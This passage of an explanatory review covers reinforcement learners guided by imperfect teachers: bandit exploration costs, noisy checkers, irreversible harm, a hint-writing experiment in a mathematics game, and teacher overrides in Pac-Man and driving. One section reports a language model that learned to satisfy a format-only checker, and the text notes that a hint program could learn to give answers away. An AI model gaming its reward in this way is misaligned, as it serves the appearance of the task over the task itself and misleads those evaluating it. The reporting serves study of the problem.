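The learner did not know this in advance, but Mandel gave it a prior that favours actions with few possible outcomes. After one trial of an action, it expects the same outcome again with a probability of about one half, and after four trials, with a probability of 80%. With a flat prior over the 273 outcomes, it would need 271 trials to reach one half. Trying each of the 25 suggestions five times would use only 125 of the learner's 2,500 steps.

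When rewards vary from trial to trial, rejection takes longer. The standard estimates come from research on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses a method that tries the remaining options in turn and drops one when the evidence clearly shows that another is better. If an option's average reward is Δ below the best, the method tries it at most on the order of log T / Δ² times in T rounds. Each trial loses Δ on average, so the total loss from that option is at most on the order of log T / Δ.

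By this estimate, a slightly inferior suggestion causes more total loss than a terrible one. The learner can quickly rule out an option that is 30 percentage points worse than the best, while one that is 3 points worse may take 100 times as many trials to rule out and cause ten times the total loss. Suggestions that are nearly right could therefore be a bigger problem for a hint program than nonsensical ones.

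The losses add up over all the bad options, so with fixed gaps the bound grows in proportion to the number of bad options. A second bound, which holds for any gaps, grows with the square root of the number of options. The benefit of more suggestions grows more slowly than either bound. In the table, going from 5 suggestions to 10 raises the poor teacher's expected best by 0.8, while going from 20 to 40 raises it by only 0.6.

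At some point, another suggestion is no longer worth testing. A learner that already has five suggestions from the poor teacher loses about 2.5 points, on average, by trying a sixth once instead of using its best. The sixth raises the expected value of the best suggestion by 0.22 points, so the learner recovers the loss after about 11 more visits to the state. For the twenty-first suggestion, recovering the loss takes about 89 visits. If each suggestion took ten trials to judge, both figures would be ten times higher. A poor teacher is therefore much more useful to a learner with many visits left than to one that will soon stop.

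*Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) studies the tradeoff facing a learner that can draw new options from an unlimited supply. Drawing more options makes it likelier that one is very good, but leaves fewer trials for finding out which. The paper assumes that the probability of drawing an option within ε of the best possible value is about ε^β, so near-optimal options are common when β is small.

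When β is below 2, the gap between the value of the learner's final choice and the best possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials. The error in estimating a single option's value shrinks at the same rate, so searching for a good option hardly slows the learner down. When β is above 2, the gap shrinks only as n^(−1/β), up to logarithmic factors. For β = 4, halving the gap takes 16 times as many trials instead of four times as many. Apart from constants, these results depend on how often the source produces options close to the best possible value, not on how good its average option is.

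### When the test is unreliable

A poor teacher's suggestions need a more accurate test than a good teacher's do. Suppose 1% of a teacher's suggestions are good, and a test passes all of the good ones and, by chance, 5% of the bad ones. Of 10,000 suggestions, 100 good and 495 bad ones pass, so only about 17% of the accepted suggestions are good. If half the teacher's suggestions were good, about 95% of those accepted by the same test would be good.

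*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes this problem in language models that keep attempting a mathematics problem until an imperfect checker accepts an answer. The more attempts the model needed, the more often the accepted answer was found to be wrong on re-examination. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that wrongly accepted answers lower the success rate by at most the number of candidates times the checker's false acceptance rate. With a false acceptance rate of 1%, five candidates can lose at most five percentage points, but with a hundred candidates the bound reaches 100 points and no longer guarantees anything.

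Hou measured how severe the effect can be by flipping a share of the checker's verdicts at random. With a perfect checker, choosing among 32 answers gave the right one for 77.2% of questions. That fell to 53.1% with 10% of verdicts flipped and 28.7% with 30% flipped. Accuracy falls most on questions with few correct answers among the 32. If only one is correct, flipping 10% of the verdicts passes about three of the 31 wrong answers, so even if the correct answer passes, it is one of about four to choose from.

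Repeated testing solves this if the errors are independent. In the example with 1% good suggestions, a second test would pass all 100 good ones and about 25 of the 495 bad ones, raising the share of good suggestions from 17% to 80%. Hou found a similar difference between choosing an answer once and training on many verdicts. When the checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped supplied the reward for training the same model, two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from a perfect checker. Random flips shrink the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers, but right answers still score higher on average, and training averages over thousands of verdicts. A learner that tries each hint on many pupils has the same advantage over one that keeps any hint that works the first time.

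Systematic error in the reward is much more serious. Hou also tried a checker that tested only whether an answer had the required format. Choosing among 32 answers with this checker gave 21.3%, hardly better than picking one at random, and training kept only 30% and 16% of the improvement in the two runs. The model learned to produce the right format in 97% of its answers, which earned it nearly the maximum reward. A hint program rewarded for the number of puzzles completed could likewise learn to give the answer away, and more trials would only reinforce this.

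A systematic error by the teacher is less harmful as long as the reward is sound. For example, a teacher in the Large Action Task might always set the same three bits wrong and guess the other 17. The average suggestion would earn −1.5. The learner would still keep the best suggestion it received and wouldn't be misled about its value, but no suggestion from this teacher could earn more than 7. A second teacher who makes different mistakes might help more than any number of further suggestions from the first.

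### When a trial can do lasting damage

The worst suggestion in the Large Action Task gives the learner a reward of −10 and may move it to a bad state. The episode ends after five steps and the next one starts afresh. Testing every suggestion is sensible under these conditions, but it can be dangerous for a robot near people or a system that recommends medical treatment. If 1% of a teacher's suggestions cause irreversible harm, trying 25 of them once each gives a 22% chance of causing such harm at least once.

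*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner risks permanent low reward if it tries either action and may miss permanent high reward if it ignores either one, and it can't tell from its observations which is which. According to the paper, the usual guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by making restrictive assumptions, such as that every error is recoverable.

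When most suggestions are bad, a learner that optimistically tries each new one has to become more cautious. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that may abstain when it has too little evidence that acting is safe. It proves that if every situation is too unlike those the learner has information about, the learner cannot safely discover which actions would be beneficial. Such a learner would reject most of a poor teacher's suggestions without testing them, including the rare good ones.

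The alternative is to ask someone before acting. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe with high probability by consulting a mentor in unfamiliar situations. But the learner relies on the mentor's answer instead of trying actions itself, so it has no safe way to discover that the answer was wrong. The mentor therefore needs to know which actions are safe, and the poor teacher in the simulation did not.

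## Educators writing hints for a mathematics game

In the summer of 2017, Mandel tested ELI with human teachers. Educators wrote hints for Riddle Books, an online game about mathematical word problems, and the learner chose which hint each pupil saw. The early results were promising but inconclusive. During the test, Mandel replaced the writers with more experienced ones instead of relying on the learner to drop their bad hints.

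### The game and its earlier hint writers

Riddle Books gives the pupil a short story, for example about a boy with two cats and a dog, and asks how many pets he has. The pupil builds a diagram with a block for the cats, a block for the dog and a brace across both for the total, then turns it into an equation. The pupil doesn't have to calculate the sum. A stuck pupil can press a hint button. The original hints follow general rules; for instance, if the total is missing from the diagram, the hint asks what the unknown part is.

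The same research group had already tried untrained writers. In *Crowdsourcing Accurate and Creative Word Problems and Hints* (2016), Chen, Mandel and colleagues paid five cents per hint to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who rewrote the generic hints to refer to the story. In a sample of 100, only half fitted the pupil's error, mentioned the story and avoided giving away the answer. One of the failures read "89 HORSES THE KING". In a second batch, whose writers had a more gradual tutorial, 84% met all three criteria, but one worker wrote almost 80% of the batch. Without the most prolific workers, the success rates were 42% for the first batch and 58% for the second.

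Mandel therefore turned to people with a background in education, expecting them to write hints good enough to show pupils directly.

### States, rewards and conditions

The state recorded the pupil's level, which of 39 types of diagram they had built, how often they had asked for a hint with that type, and their progress towards mastery. The learner could show the default hint or any hint the writers had added for that situation.

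The learner received a reward of −1 if a pupil quit before mastering the addition levels. If the pupil mastered them, the reward was 1 minus 0.05 for each level taken, so mastery after four levels earned 0.8. The learner could earn a similar bonus in the next part of the game, which mixed addition and subtraction, but received no penalty if the pupil quit there.

To master addition, a pupil had to complete two of the last three levels with no hints and fewer than two mistakes. A hint could therefore help a pupil reach mastery only by keeping them in the game or by teaching them something they could use on later levels.

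The game ran on two popular educational websites and assigned each pupil at random to one of three conditions. The control condition offered only the default hints. Educators added hints for randomly chosen situations in the Random condition, and for situations chosen by Expected Local Improvement (ELI) in the ELI condition. In each round, the educators wrote five hints for Random and five for ELI without knowing which were which. The learner started with data from 616 earlier pupils and updated its policies every night.

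### Changes to the algorithm

In the simulations, the teacher added one action to one state at a time. In Riddle Books, the same hint about a misplaced brace suits a pupil's first and second requests for help, so Mandel grouped states with the same level and type of diagram and made each new hint available throughout its group. A group's score was the average of its states' ELI scores. A sum would have favoured large groups, where the learner might waste many trials on states that didn't need the hint. Because it is more convenient for people to write several hints in one sitting, ELI chose groups in batches, taking the five with the highest scores for a batch of five.

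ELI made the right requests only in the third version of the experiment. In the first, it kept selecting the same group. The second took account of groups, but ELI eventually selected situations that few pupils reached, and it never returned to a group it had already selected.

The problem in the second version was the learner's prior, which gave equal weight to every possible outcome of a hint. Most of these outcomes, such as the pupil asking for help again with a different diagram, carried no reward, so the optimistic estimates that normally steer ELI away from rarely visited states were too low. The third version put at least three quarters of the prior's weight on outcomes with a reward, such as quitting or reaching mastery. ELI then chose sensibly, although the non-starving lemma no longer strictly applied, since it assumes equal weights.

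### From weak hints to new writers

With the third version, many more pupils saw new hints in the ELI condition than in Random, but they did no better than those in Control, so the new hints seemed to make little difference.

The fourth version let the writers highlight parts of the screen. All three conditions performed about equally, and hints with highlights slightly reduced immediate reward on average. Mandel suggests that highlights may help a pupil solve the current problem without contributing much to long-term learning.

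In the fifth version, hints became questions that the pupil had to answer correctly before continuing, either with yes or no or with one of three labels from the problem. The rewards looked promising, but the hints were poor, especially in grammar. For the sixth version, Mandel switched to two educators with more experience. One had a master's degree in education and six years of high school teaching, and the other had a doctorate in mathematics education and two years of teaching high school mathematics.

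In principle, the learner could have filtered the earlier writers' hints, as it did with the simulated poor teacher's. The thesis does not explain why Mandel replaced the writers instead, but one likely reason is that the reward did not measure grammar. A children's educational game should not show ungrammatical text, even if pupils who read it reach mastery just as quickly.

Filtering would also have been slow. In the sixth version, only about 15 pupils per condition per weekday asked for a hint in the levels under study. If 40% of pupils reached mastery after one hint and 50% after another, a conventional statistical test would need about 390 pupils per hint to detect the difference reliably. Collecting that many would take more than ten weeks, even using every qualifying pupil in one condition. The learner can start to favour the better hint before the evidence is that strong, but it can't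 sort through many hints in a few weeks.

The learning algorithm quickly tried new hints wherever they applied. Mandel notes that a pupil who pressed the hint button several times could keep seeing the same hint, which was frustrating.

The sixth version changed the hint writers and also fixed a bug that had made the learner predict that many pupils would continue to the next part of the game when they had actually stopped playing. No condition compared the old writers with the new ones, so it is unclear how much better hints from experienced educators are.

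### Results of the sixth version

The sixth version started on 21 June 2017. By the time of the thesis, the two educators had added 15 hints to each of the Random and ELI conditions, in three sessions about a week apart. Their hints made up 34% of all hints shown in the ELI condition, compared with 4% in Random. The 14 levels and 39 diagram types allow up to 546 groups, so a hint for a randomly chosen group may reach hardly anyone. The difference in percentages is good evidence that ELI chose useful places to request hints, but it doesn't show whether the hints helped.

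The ELI condition had 29% less negative reward than Control. According to Mandel, getting at least 15% more pupils to master addition could produce a difference of that size. However, Mandel called the results "not fully conclusive" because the data were noisy and relatively few, and planned to continue for at least another week. Three weeks at the reported rate would give only about 225 pupils per condition.

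The Random condition gives a rough idea of the noise. Its pupils saw default hints 96% of the time, so they should have done about as well as those in Control, but they seemed to do better. In the third version, pupils in the Random condition had done slightly worse than those in Control, though almost none of them saw the new hints then either. Mandel suspected that the larger game file might have had an effect in that version, but chance could explain both differences and some of ELI's lead.

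The learner seems to have rejected some of the experienced educators' hints. The share of expert hints in the ELI condition peaked and then fell between the second and third batches. Mandel takes this as a sign that many of the hints were not useful, or at least showed no clear benefit. With so few pupils, the learner may have dropped some good hints too.

Mandel appears not to have published later results from the experiment. Mandel's own publication list includes papers up to 2023 but none about this deployment.

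### Writers who never learn what worked

Everyone who wrote hints for Riddle Books could presumably solve its addition problems, but it is much harder to write a hint that helps a child with a particular wrong diagram do better on later levels. Several people asked Mandel for more training, and Mandel tried to give them feedback but doubted that anyone had "sufficient expertise in this task to be able to train others".

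The writers also got almost no information about how their hints performed, and Mandel describes them as largely "blind". The interface listed the existing hints and asked for something very different, but did not show whether those hints had helped. A writer with a mistaken idea of what helps pupils could therefore keep writing hints based on it, even if the learning algorithm dropped each one.

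A much larger study suggests that even experts need this feedback. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated about 43,000 hints and other aids in science courses run by the nonprofit CK-12. Experts had written all of them, and the system assigned them at random to pupils who had answered a question incorrectly. In biology, the aids raised the share of correct second attempts by 6.1 percentage points on average, but a substantial number worked no better than giving no help.

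One question about membrane proteins shows how hard it is to predict which hints will help. Without help, 31% of pupils got it right on the second attempt. A hint explaining the prefix "mono-" raised this to 69%, but only 26% answered correctly after a hint explaining the word "integral". Each figure comes from about 900 pupils or more. Both hints define part of a technical term, and a writer without this data might reasonably have chosen either.

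Schmucker and colleagues used the data to choose an aid for each question, then compared these choices with random ones in 166,000 live practice sessions. In biology, the share of sessions in which pupils reached the target of ten correct answers rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. The average aid was helpful, unlike in Mandel's simulation, so this result shows the benefit of filtering suggestions from decent teachers rather than poor ones.

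Even with at least a hundred pupils per aid, long-term effects were hard to detect. Across the six courses, 70.5% of questions had aids that differed significantly in their effect on the second attempt, but only 11% had aids that differed significantly in their effect on estimated ability over the whole session. Mandel's algorithm had to evaluate hints by a long-term outcome with far fewer pupils. Schmucker and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a learning algorithm with an average of 6.5 observations per aid did only slightly better than random choice.

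Schmucker and colleagues say that writers could also use the estimates to see which aids need revision. They argue that better content would probably help more than a more complicated method of choosing aids. They did not test whether writers produce better aids after seeing the estimates.

Mandel suggests showing writers examples of good hints or having them judge one another's work. In *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere*, Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill studied a related idea, giving crowdworkers product comparisons written by earlier workers as examples. This could help with a task that has no recognised experts, though someone or something still has to identify the good examples.

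### Explanations written by other learners

The most closely comparable published experiment is more encouraging about untrained writers. In *AXIS*, Williams, Kim and colleagues (2016) asked 150 people on Mechanical Turk to solve four mathematics problems and explain the answers. They rated their relevant school and work experience in the top quarter of the general population in only 4.7% of cases.

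Participants wrote 60 to 72 explanations per problem. A filter kept only explanations longer than 60 characters whose writers claimed above-average knowledge of such problems and thought the explanation likely to help others, which left 9 to 12 per problem. A learning algorithm then chose which of these to show, using later participants' helpfulness ratings as its reward.

Williams and colleagues tested the explanations on 524 new people. Accuracy rose by 12 percentage points among those who saw the selected explanations, compared with 2.7 points among those who practised without explanations. The discarded explanations raised it by only 2 points, so most of what the untrained writers wrote seems to have been of little use. The selected explanations did not differ significantly from those of an experienced instructional designer, although this does not prove they were equally good.

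The filter contributed to the result along with the learning algorithm, since it had already removed more than four in five explanations. The experiment shows that a system can get useful explanations from a mostly inexpert group without an expert reading each one. Expertise may still matter, because one of the filter's criteria was the writer's own claim to above-average knowledge.

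## Weak teachers who override the learner's action

A learner can decline a bad suggestion, but an override takes effect immediately, so the teacher's average quality matters too. In the earlier example, the teacher's five suggestions earned −4, −2, −1, 0 and 3, and the learner could settle on the one that earned 3. If the teacher instead took control on every visit and picked one of the five at random, the learner would earn −0.8 on average, no matter how much it had learned.

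*UOPD* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, contains a theorem that relates the change in total reward to the value of each of the teacher's actions compared with the action it replaced. Even a teacher who is usually right can therefore lower the total reward. If 70 of 100 overrides gain 1 point each and the other 30 lose 3 points each, the total falls by 20 points.

A system can limit the damage from a weak teacher by capping the number of overrides, or by allowing an override only when the learner's action seems clearly worse than the teacher's.

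### Advice on a budget

Torrey and Taylor studied how to ration advice between two reinforcement learning programs. The teacher had already learned the task and could advise the learner a fixed number of times. The advice always overrode the learner's own choice of action, but the learner could choose differently the next time it reached that state, unless the teacher stepped in again.

They compared four rules for spending the budget:

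- Early advising uses it up in the first states the learner meets.
- Importance advising saves it for states where the teacher's highest and lowest Q-values differ by at least some threshold.
- Mistake correcting adds a condition. The learner announces its next action, and the teacher replaces it only if the state is important and the teacher would have acted differently.
- Predictive advising does the same without the announcement. The teacher guesses the learner's next action from its recent behaviour.

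In Pac-Man, the learner trained for 1,000 games, and the teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the teacher could give advice 100 times.

Correcting mistakes worked best overall in Pac-Man, and saving advice for important states was usually a little better than giving it all at the start. Predicting the learner's moves sometimes worked as well as having the learner announce them. In Mountain Car, the rules' results differed less, and predictive advising lost its advantage because the teacher predicted only about half of the moves correctly.

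Torrey and Taylor also tried teachers that were worse than their learners would eventually become. These teachers represented Pac-Man with 16 crude features and could reach about 2,600 points a game, while their learners used seven better features and could reach 3,800. Mistake correcting and predictive advising still sped up learning, and the learners eventually outperformed their teachers. The other two rules made no significant difference, and no teacher slowed its learner down. The weaker teachers did best by using up their advice quickly, before the learners overtook them.

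A player who moves at random averages 250 points, so a teacher who scores 2,600 is far better than a beginner. The experiment shows only that a teacher can help a learner with more potential, not that a poor teacher can help. Torrey and Taylor also reported the best of ten thresholds for each pair, which gives the rules that use a threshold an advantage over early advising.

The learner's starting estimates affect how much advice helps. Torrey and Taylor set the initial Q-values low, because a learner with high initial values prefers actions it has not tried and puts off repeating the advised ones. Low initial values presumably do harm when the advice is bad, because the learner will keep repeating a mediocre action as long as the untried alternatives look even worse.

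### Good players and good teachers

A budget limits how much advice the teacher gives but does not determine who should give it. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) trained six Pac-Man programs that differed mainly in how they weighed future rewards. Each then advised several types of learner on every fourth move, up to 1,000 times.

The best teacher averaged only 2,608 points as a player, while the best player averaged 3,634. The worst player, which averaged 2,493, improved every type of learner and taught almost as well as the best teacher. These two teachers had the most consistent scores, with standard deviations that were 28% of their averages, compared with 33% to 48% for the other four. One of the less consistent teachers made learners with the same weighting of future rewards significantly worse.

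Fachantidis and colleagues explain that a teacher's Q-value for an action assumes the teacher will also choose the actions that follow. Luring the ghosts towards a power pellet is excellent if the next few moves reach the pellet in time, but it may be fatal if the learner then turns the other way. A teacher who advises only occasionally should recommend actions that work out reasonably well whatever the learner does next.

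The evidence that consistency makes a good teacher is fairly weak. In a second experiment with 30 teachers trained in the same way, a learner's score had a correlation of −0.3 with its teacher's relative variability and 0.3 with its teacher's own average score. The second correlation was just short of statistical significance. Consistency therefore predicted the learner's score about as well as skill did, but both were weak predictors.

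### What a bad teacher costs before the budget runs out

*Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Zhan and Taylor, 2015) proves that a teacher who can override only a finite number of actions, however bad, cannot change what a Q-learning agent eventually learns if the agent meets the usual convergence conditions. Q-learning is a standard method that updates each estimate using the best available next action. It finds the correct values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. A finite number of overrides doesn't break these conditions, so the learner reaches the same values as it would without a teacher. For the same reason, a finite amount of good advice cannot raise its final performance.

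This proof covers learners that store a separate value for every action in every state. Under further assumptions, Zhan and Taylor extend it to learners that estimate these values as weighted sums of features, but not to neural networks.

They also measured what the learner loses during training. In their first test, the learner moves left or right along a chain of 50 states and loses a point for every step until it reaches the right end. The worst teacher always sends it left. In Pac-Man, the worst teacher waits until the learner is about to make a mistake and then imposes the action with the lowest Q-value. Each teacher could intervene up to 1,000 times.

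| Teacher | Chain: steps in the last episode | Chain: steps in all episodes | Pac-Man: final score | Pac-Man: total over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal or nearly so | 54.0 | 29,007 | 3,747 | 341,791 |
| None | 54.1 | 42,355 | 3,767 | 318,073 |
| Random | 54.6 | 41,671 | 3,650 | 313,151 |
| Always the worst action | 54.3 | 43,965 | 3,775 | 307,926 |

All four learners finished the chain in about 54 steps, close to the best possible for a learner that still makes one move in ten at random. Each piece of advice from the good teacher saved about 13 steps, while each piece from the bad teacher added only about 1.6. A wrong step in the chain wastes one move and about one more to undo it, whereas a beginner left alone may wander for a long time.

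In Pac-Man, the worst teacher lowered the total by about 3%. The scores come from test games without advice, so they leave out the points the learner lost while obeying the teacher.

These losses are small because the learner can recover from mistakes in both tasks. The worst outcome in Pac-Man is the end of one game. A robot that breaks its gripper on the teacher's orders cannot keep trying every action in every state, so the proof does not apply to it.

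Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, give a bound on the reward a learner loses compared with acting optimally from the start. In the simplest case, the teacher always has the same share β of the control, and would lose ρ times as much reward as the learner would alone. The teacher then multiplies the bound on the loss by

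1 − β + ρβ

If teacher and learner share control equally, a teacher with ρ = 0.2 reduces the bound by 40%, and one with ρ = 3 doubles it.

The ratio ρ also changes over time. A fixed, imperfect teacher keeps losing reward at the same rate, while the learner's losses slow as it improves, so any imperfect teacher eventually hinders the learner. Zhan and colleagues recommend reducing the teacher's share quickly from one round of training to the next.

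Rationing interventions is less suitable when the teacher is there to prevent accidents, because a safety driver must keep watching the road even after reaching a limit of 1,000 interventions.

### Taking over when the learner's action looks worse

Many methods let the teacher take over whenever the learner does something the teacher would not do. This is a problem when the learner is right. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The learner tries to overtake, but the cautious teacher would keep following. If the teacher takes over at every disagreement, the learner never overtakes and cannot discover that doing so yields more reward.

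Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control, compares values instead of actions. The teacher takes over in state s if

V_T(s) − E[Q_T(s, a)] > ε

V_T(s) is the total future reward if the teacher drives from now on. Q_T(s, a) is the total if the learner takes action a first and the teacher drives after that. E averages over the actions the learner might choose, and ε is the largest loss the teacher will tolerate. Suppose the teacher would earn 40 points by following the slow vehicle, and 39.5 if the learner first steered slightly to the left. With ε = 1.2, the learner keeps control because the loss is only 0.5. If steering left would put the car in the path of a faster one and lower the total to 10, the teacher takes over.

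Xue and colleagues have to estimate both values. They first let the teacher drive for 50,000 steps, adding random noise to its controls so that it encounters more varied situations. They then train ten neural networks on this experience, each from different random starting weights. The networks' estimates tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones, so the teacher also takes over when the variance of the estimates for the learner's action exceeds a second threshold.

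The learner uses the task reward to train on both the teacher's steps and its own. If the teacher brakes for no reason, the learner records the action with its poor result and does not have to copy it. The learner also loses a point for the step before each takeover, which discourages it from relying on the teacher. Without this penalty, the teacher might keep steering the car into situations the learner would not reach alone, and the learner would get little practice driving by itself. Xue and colleagues chose thresholds that kept the teacher in control for less than 5% of the steps on average. Removing either the penalty or the set of networks made the method perform worse.

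### What the guarantee covers

Xue and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well the teacher and learner drive together during training:

J(mixed) ≥ J(teacher) − ε / (1 − γ)

J is the expected total reward, discounted by γ at each step. The proof compares the mixed driver with the teacher one step at a time. The mixed driver loses nothing on steps the teacher controls and at most ε on steps the learner controls, because the teacher would take over if the loss were larger. The discounted losses add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε / (1 − γ). The paper's main text multiplies this term by a factor that depends on how often the teacher takes over, but the restatement in the appendix omits that factor.

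This guarantee assumes that the teacher's values are exact, but the algorithm uses estimates. It also covers only the mixed driver, not the learner once it drives alone. With the settings in the driving tests, ε = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, it allows the mixed driver to score up to 120 points below the teacher, which is six times the bonus for reaching the destination.

The limit also depends on the teacher's own score, so it guarantees very little when the teacher is terrible. The safety guarantee has the same weakness, because it limits the expected penalty for accidents during training to the teacher's own penalty plus two other terms, one of which grows as the mixed driver earns more reward than the teacher. Xue and colleagues nevertheless describe the safety guarantee as unaffected by the teacher's performance.

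They also derive an upper limit on the return of methods that intervene when the learner's action differs from the teacher's, and conclude that a weak teacher limits how well these methods perform. The upper limit contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99. At that γ, the discounted return can't exceed 100 times the maximum reward per step, so the upper limit usually rules out nothing. The driving experiments are better evidence for the conclusion.

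### Driving with high, medium and low teachers

Xue and colleagues ran most of their tests in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 100 training scenes and 50 new scenes for testing. The car earns reward for speed and distance, plus 20 points on arrival. A separate cost increases by 1 whenever the car crashes or leaves the lane. The researchers used programs instead of people as teachers. They trained a driver by ordinary reinforcement learning and saved copies at different stages to get teachers of high, medium and low skill.

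| Method | When the teacher takes over | Result with medium and low teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-Student Shared Control | The learner's action has a much lower estimated value, or the situation is unfamiliar | Learner surpassed the teacher |
| EGPO | The learner's action is one the teacher would be unlikely to choose | Teacher's skill limited the learner |
| Importance advising | The values of the teacher's possible actions differ widely | Teacher's skill limited the learner |

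With Teacher-Student Shared Control, the learner's performance levelled off within 200,000 steps whichever teacher it had. In the paper's learning curves, the other two methods do much worse with medium and low teachers, and they also led to more crashes and lane departures during training. In one scene, the learner trained with the value test overtook a slow vehicle, while the learner whose teacher intervened based on differences between their actions stayed behind it.

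Comparing actions can still work when the teacher is nearly right. EGPO was the best method on a simple balancing task with one control, where the teacher's actions needed only slight adjustment. It struggled on a walking task and a hopping task, where the best action was often far from the teacher's.

### Value estimates from a weak driver

The value test works from the weak teacher's own experience. A teacher who soon crashes whatever happens will have low values for nearly all actions, so the gap will rarely exceed ε and the teacher will mostly leave the learner alone. This may partly explain why the teacher's skill mattered so little in the driving tests.

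How much a weak teacher contributes is also unclear. Learners with the low teacher still trained more safely and efficiently than those using ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher. But the algorithm stores the teacher's first 50,000 steps with the learner's training data, so some of the benefit may come from that early experience instead of the takeovers.

A more serious problem is that Q_T measures an action's value on the assumption that the teacher will finish whatever the learner starts. If the teacher can pull out to overtake but cannot merge back safely, pulling out will have a low value even if the learner could complete the manoeuvre. The teacher may take over every time, and the learner will learn from the penalty not to try. More driving by the same teacher would not correct this, because the low value would be accurate for that teacher. Whether an override helps a learner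 that will soon drive alone depends instead on the action's value when the learner continues.

The threshold offers some protection because one small steering movement seldom changes the value much, so the learner may get far enough into a manoeuvre to show that it works. A higher threshold gives the learner more freedom but also permits more dangerous mistakes.

The check for unfamiliar situations gives the teacher control when the networks disagree, but the teacher often has little experience of those situations either. Giving it control makes sense only if the weak teacher is still safer there than the learner. The ten networks also train on the same data, so their outputs can agree and still be wrong.

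Using the method with a person would be difficult. At ten steps a second, the first 50,000 steps would take about 83 minutes of driving, with random noise in the controls. Computing the gap would also require knowing what the person would do at each step.

### The same takeover, followed by copying

The value test does not protect a learner that copies whatever the teacher does after taking over. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, use almost the same test for imitation learning, without a task reward. An expert takes over when the value of the learner's action is more than p below that of the expert's, and the learner then copies the expert's actions from those moments. They show that the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

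pH + δεH²

Here H is the number of steps in the task, δ is the share of steps on which the expert takes over, and ε is now the rate of copying errors. If the expert takes over on every step, p = 0 and δ = 1. With 100 steps and a copying error of 1%, the bound is 100 points, which is also the maximum possible score when each step gives at most 1 point. If p = 0.1 reduced the expert's share to a tenth of the steps, the bound would fall to 20 points.

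Fewer takeovers can therefore make the learner a better imitator, but the bound measures the learner's success relative to the expert's. If the expert always follows slow vehicles, a learner that does the same has no shortfall. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) returns to comparing actions. Its learner predicts when its action will differ from the expert's and asks for help then. This reduces the time the expert spends watching, but it makes sense only if the expert is worth copying.

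### Other ways to decide when to take over

Two later methods avoid relying on the weak teacher's value estimates. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure danger directly. Their teacher learned to drive in a simpler setting, where it was rewarded only for moving, and it supervises a learner changing lanes on a motorway. It takes over when the car is too close to another vehicle for its speed. If the safe gap is two seconds, a car travelling at 25 metres per second should stay 50 metres away, and at 25 metres the danger score is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The danger score that triggers a takeover depends on how safely the learner has driven recently, so a learner that improves gets more freedom.

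This test does not depend on how well the teacher drives, but it triggers only once the car is too close. Compared with a standard safety-constrained learner without a teacher, the method reduced the crash rate by 75% and raised average speed by 6.9%. Huang and colleagues also changed how the learner weighs the teacher's data and estimates the value of its own actions, so the takeover rule may account for only part of the improvement.

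The other approach is to ask the person to judge each takeover. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) trains a separate program to decide when a person should take control. After each short takeover, the person answers two questions: whether the request for help was justified, and whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one. The learner never trains on the person's actions and has no task reward. It learns only to avoid whatever leads to a takeover.

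Xue, An and Yan used programs as teachers in simulated walking and running tasks. The programs had about 20%, 50% or 100% of the best available skill. The table compares their method, AGSA, with DAgger, which copies the teacher. Random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Task | Method | Low teacher | Medium teacher | High teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | DAgger | 20 | 39 | 71 |
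| Hopper | AGSA | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Walker2d | DAgger | 12 | 20 | 58 |
| Walker2d | AGSA | 114 | 109 | 129 |
| HalfCheetah | DAgger | 18 | 32 | 53 |
| HalfCheetah | AGSA | 83 | 89 | 90 |

The teacher's skill at controlling the robot hardly affected AGSA, but the weak teachers were poor only at control. The program that simulated their answers compared true rewards and estimated values, so a teacher who controlled the robot badly could still judge its walking well. Those judgements mattered a great deal, since AGSA's average score on Walker2d fell from 118 to 36 without the comparisons between stretches.

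Xue, An and Yan also tested AGSA with students who knew little about the MetaDrive simulator, and they added random delays to the controls. The AGSA learner reached its destination in 40% of test drives, compared with 19% for the next best method. People were involved in about 40% of the training steps, while the next best method required them to watch throughout. But the AGSA learner averaged 5.8 safety violations per test drive, compared with 3.9 for the next best method. Longer drives may explain part of this difference, since a car that fails early has less time to leave the lane or hit something.

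## Learning from when a person intervenes

The weak teachers in the AGSA experiments controlled robots badly but judged them well. RLIF, Luo and colleagues' method for training a learner to avoid interventions, depends on this combination.

### An interruption as a penalty

RLIF's only reward is −1 for the step before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The learner gets the highest possible total, 0, if the teacher never intervenes.

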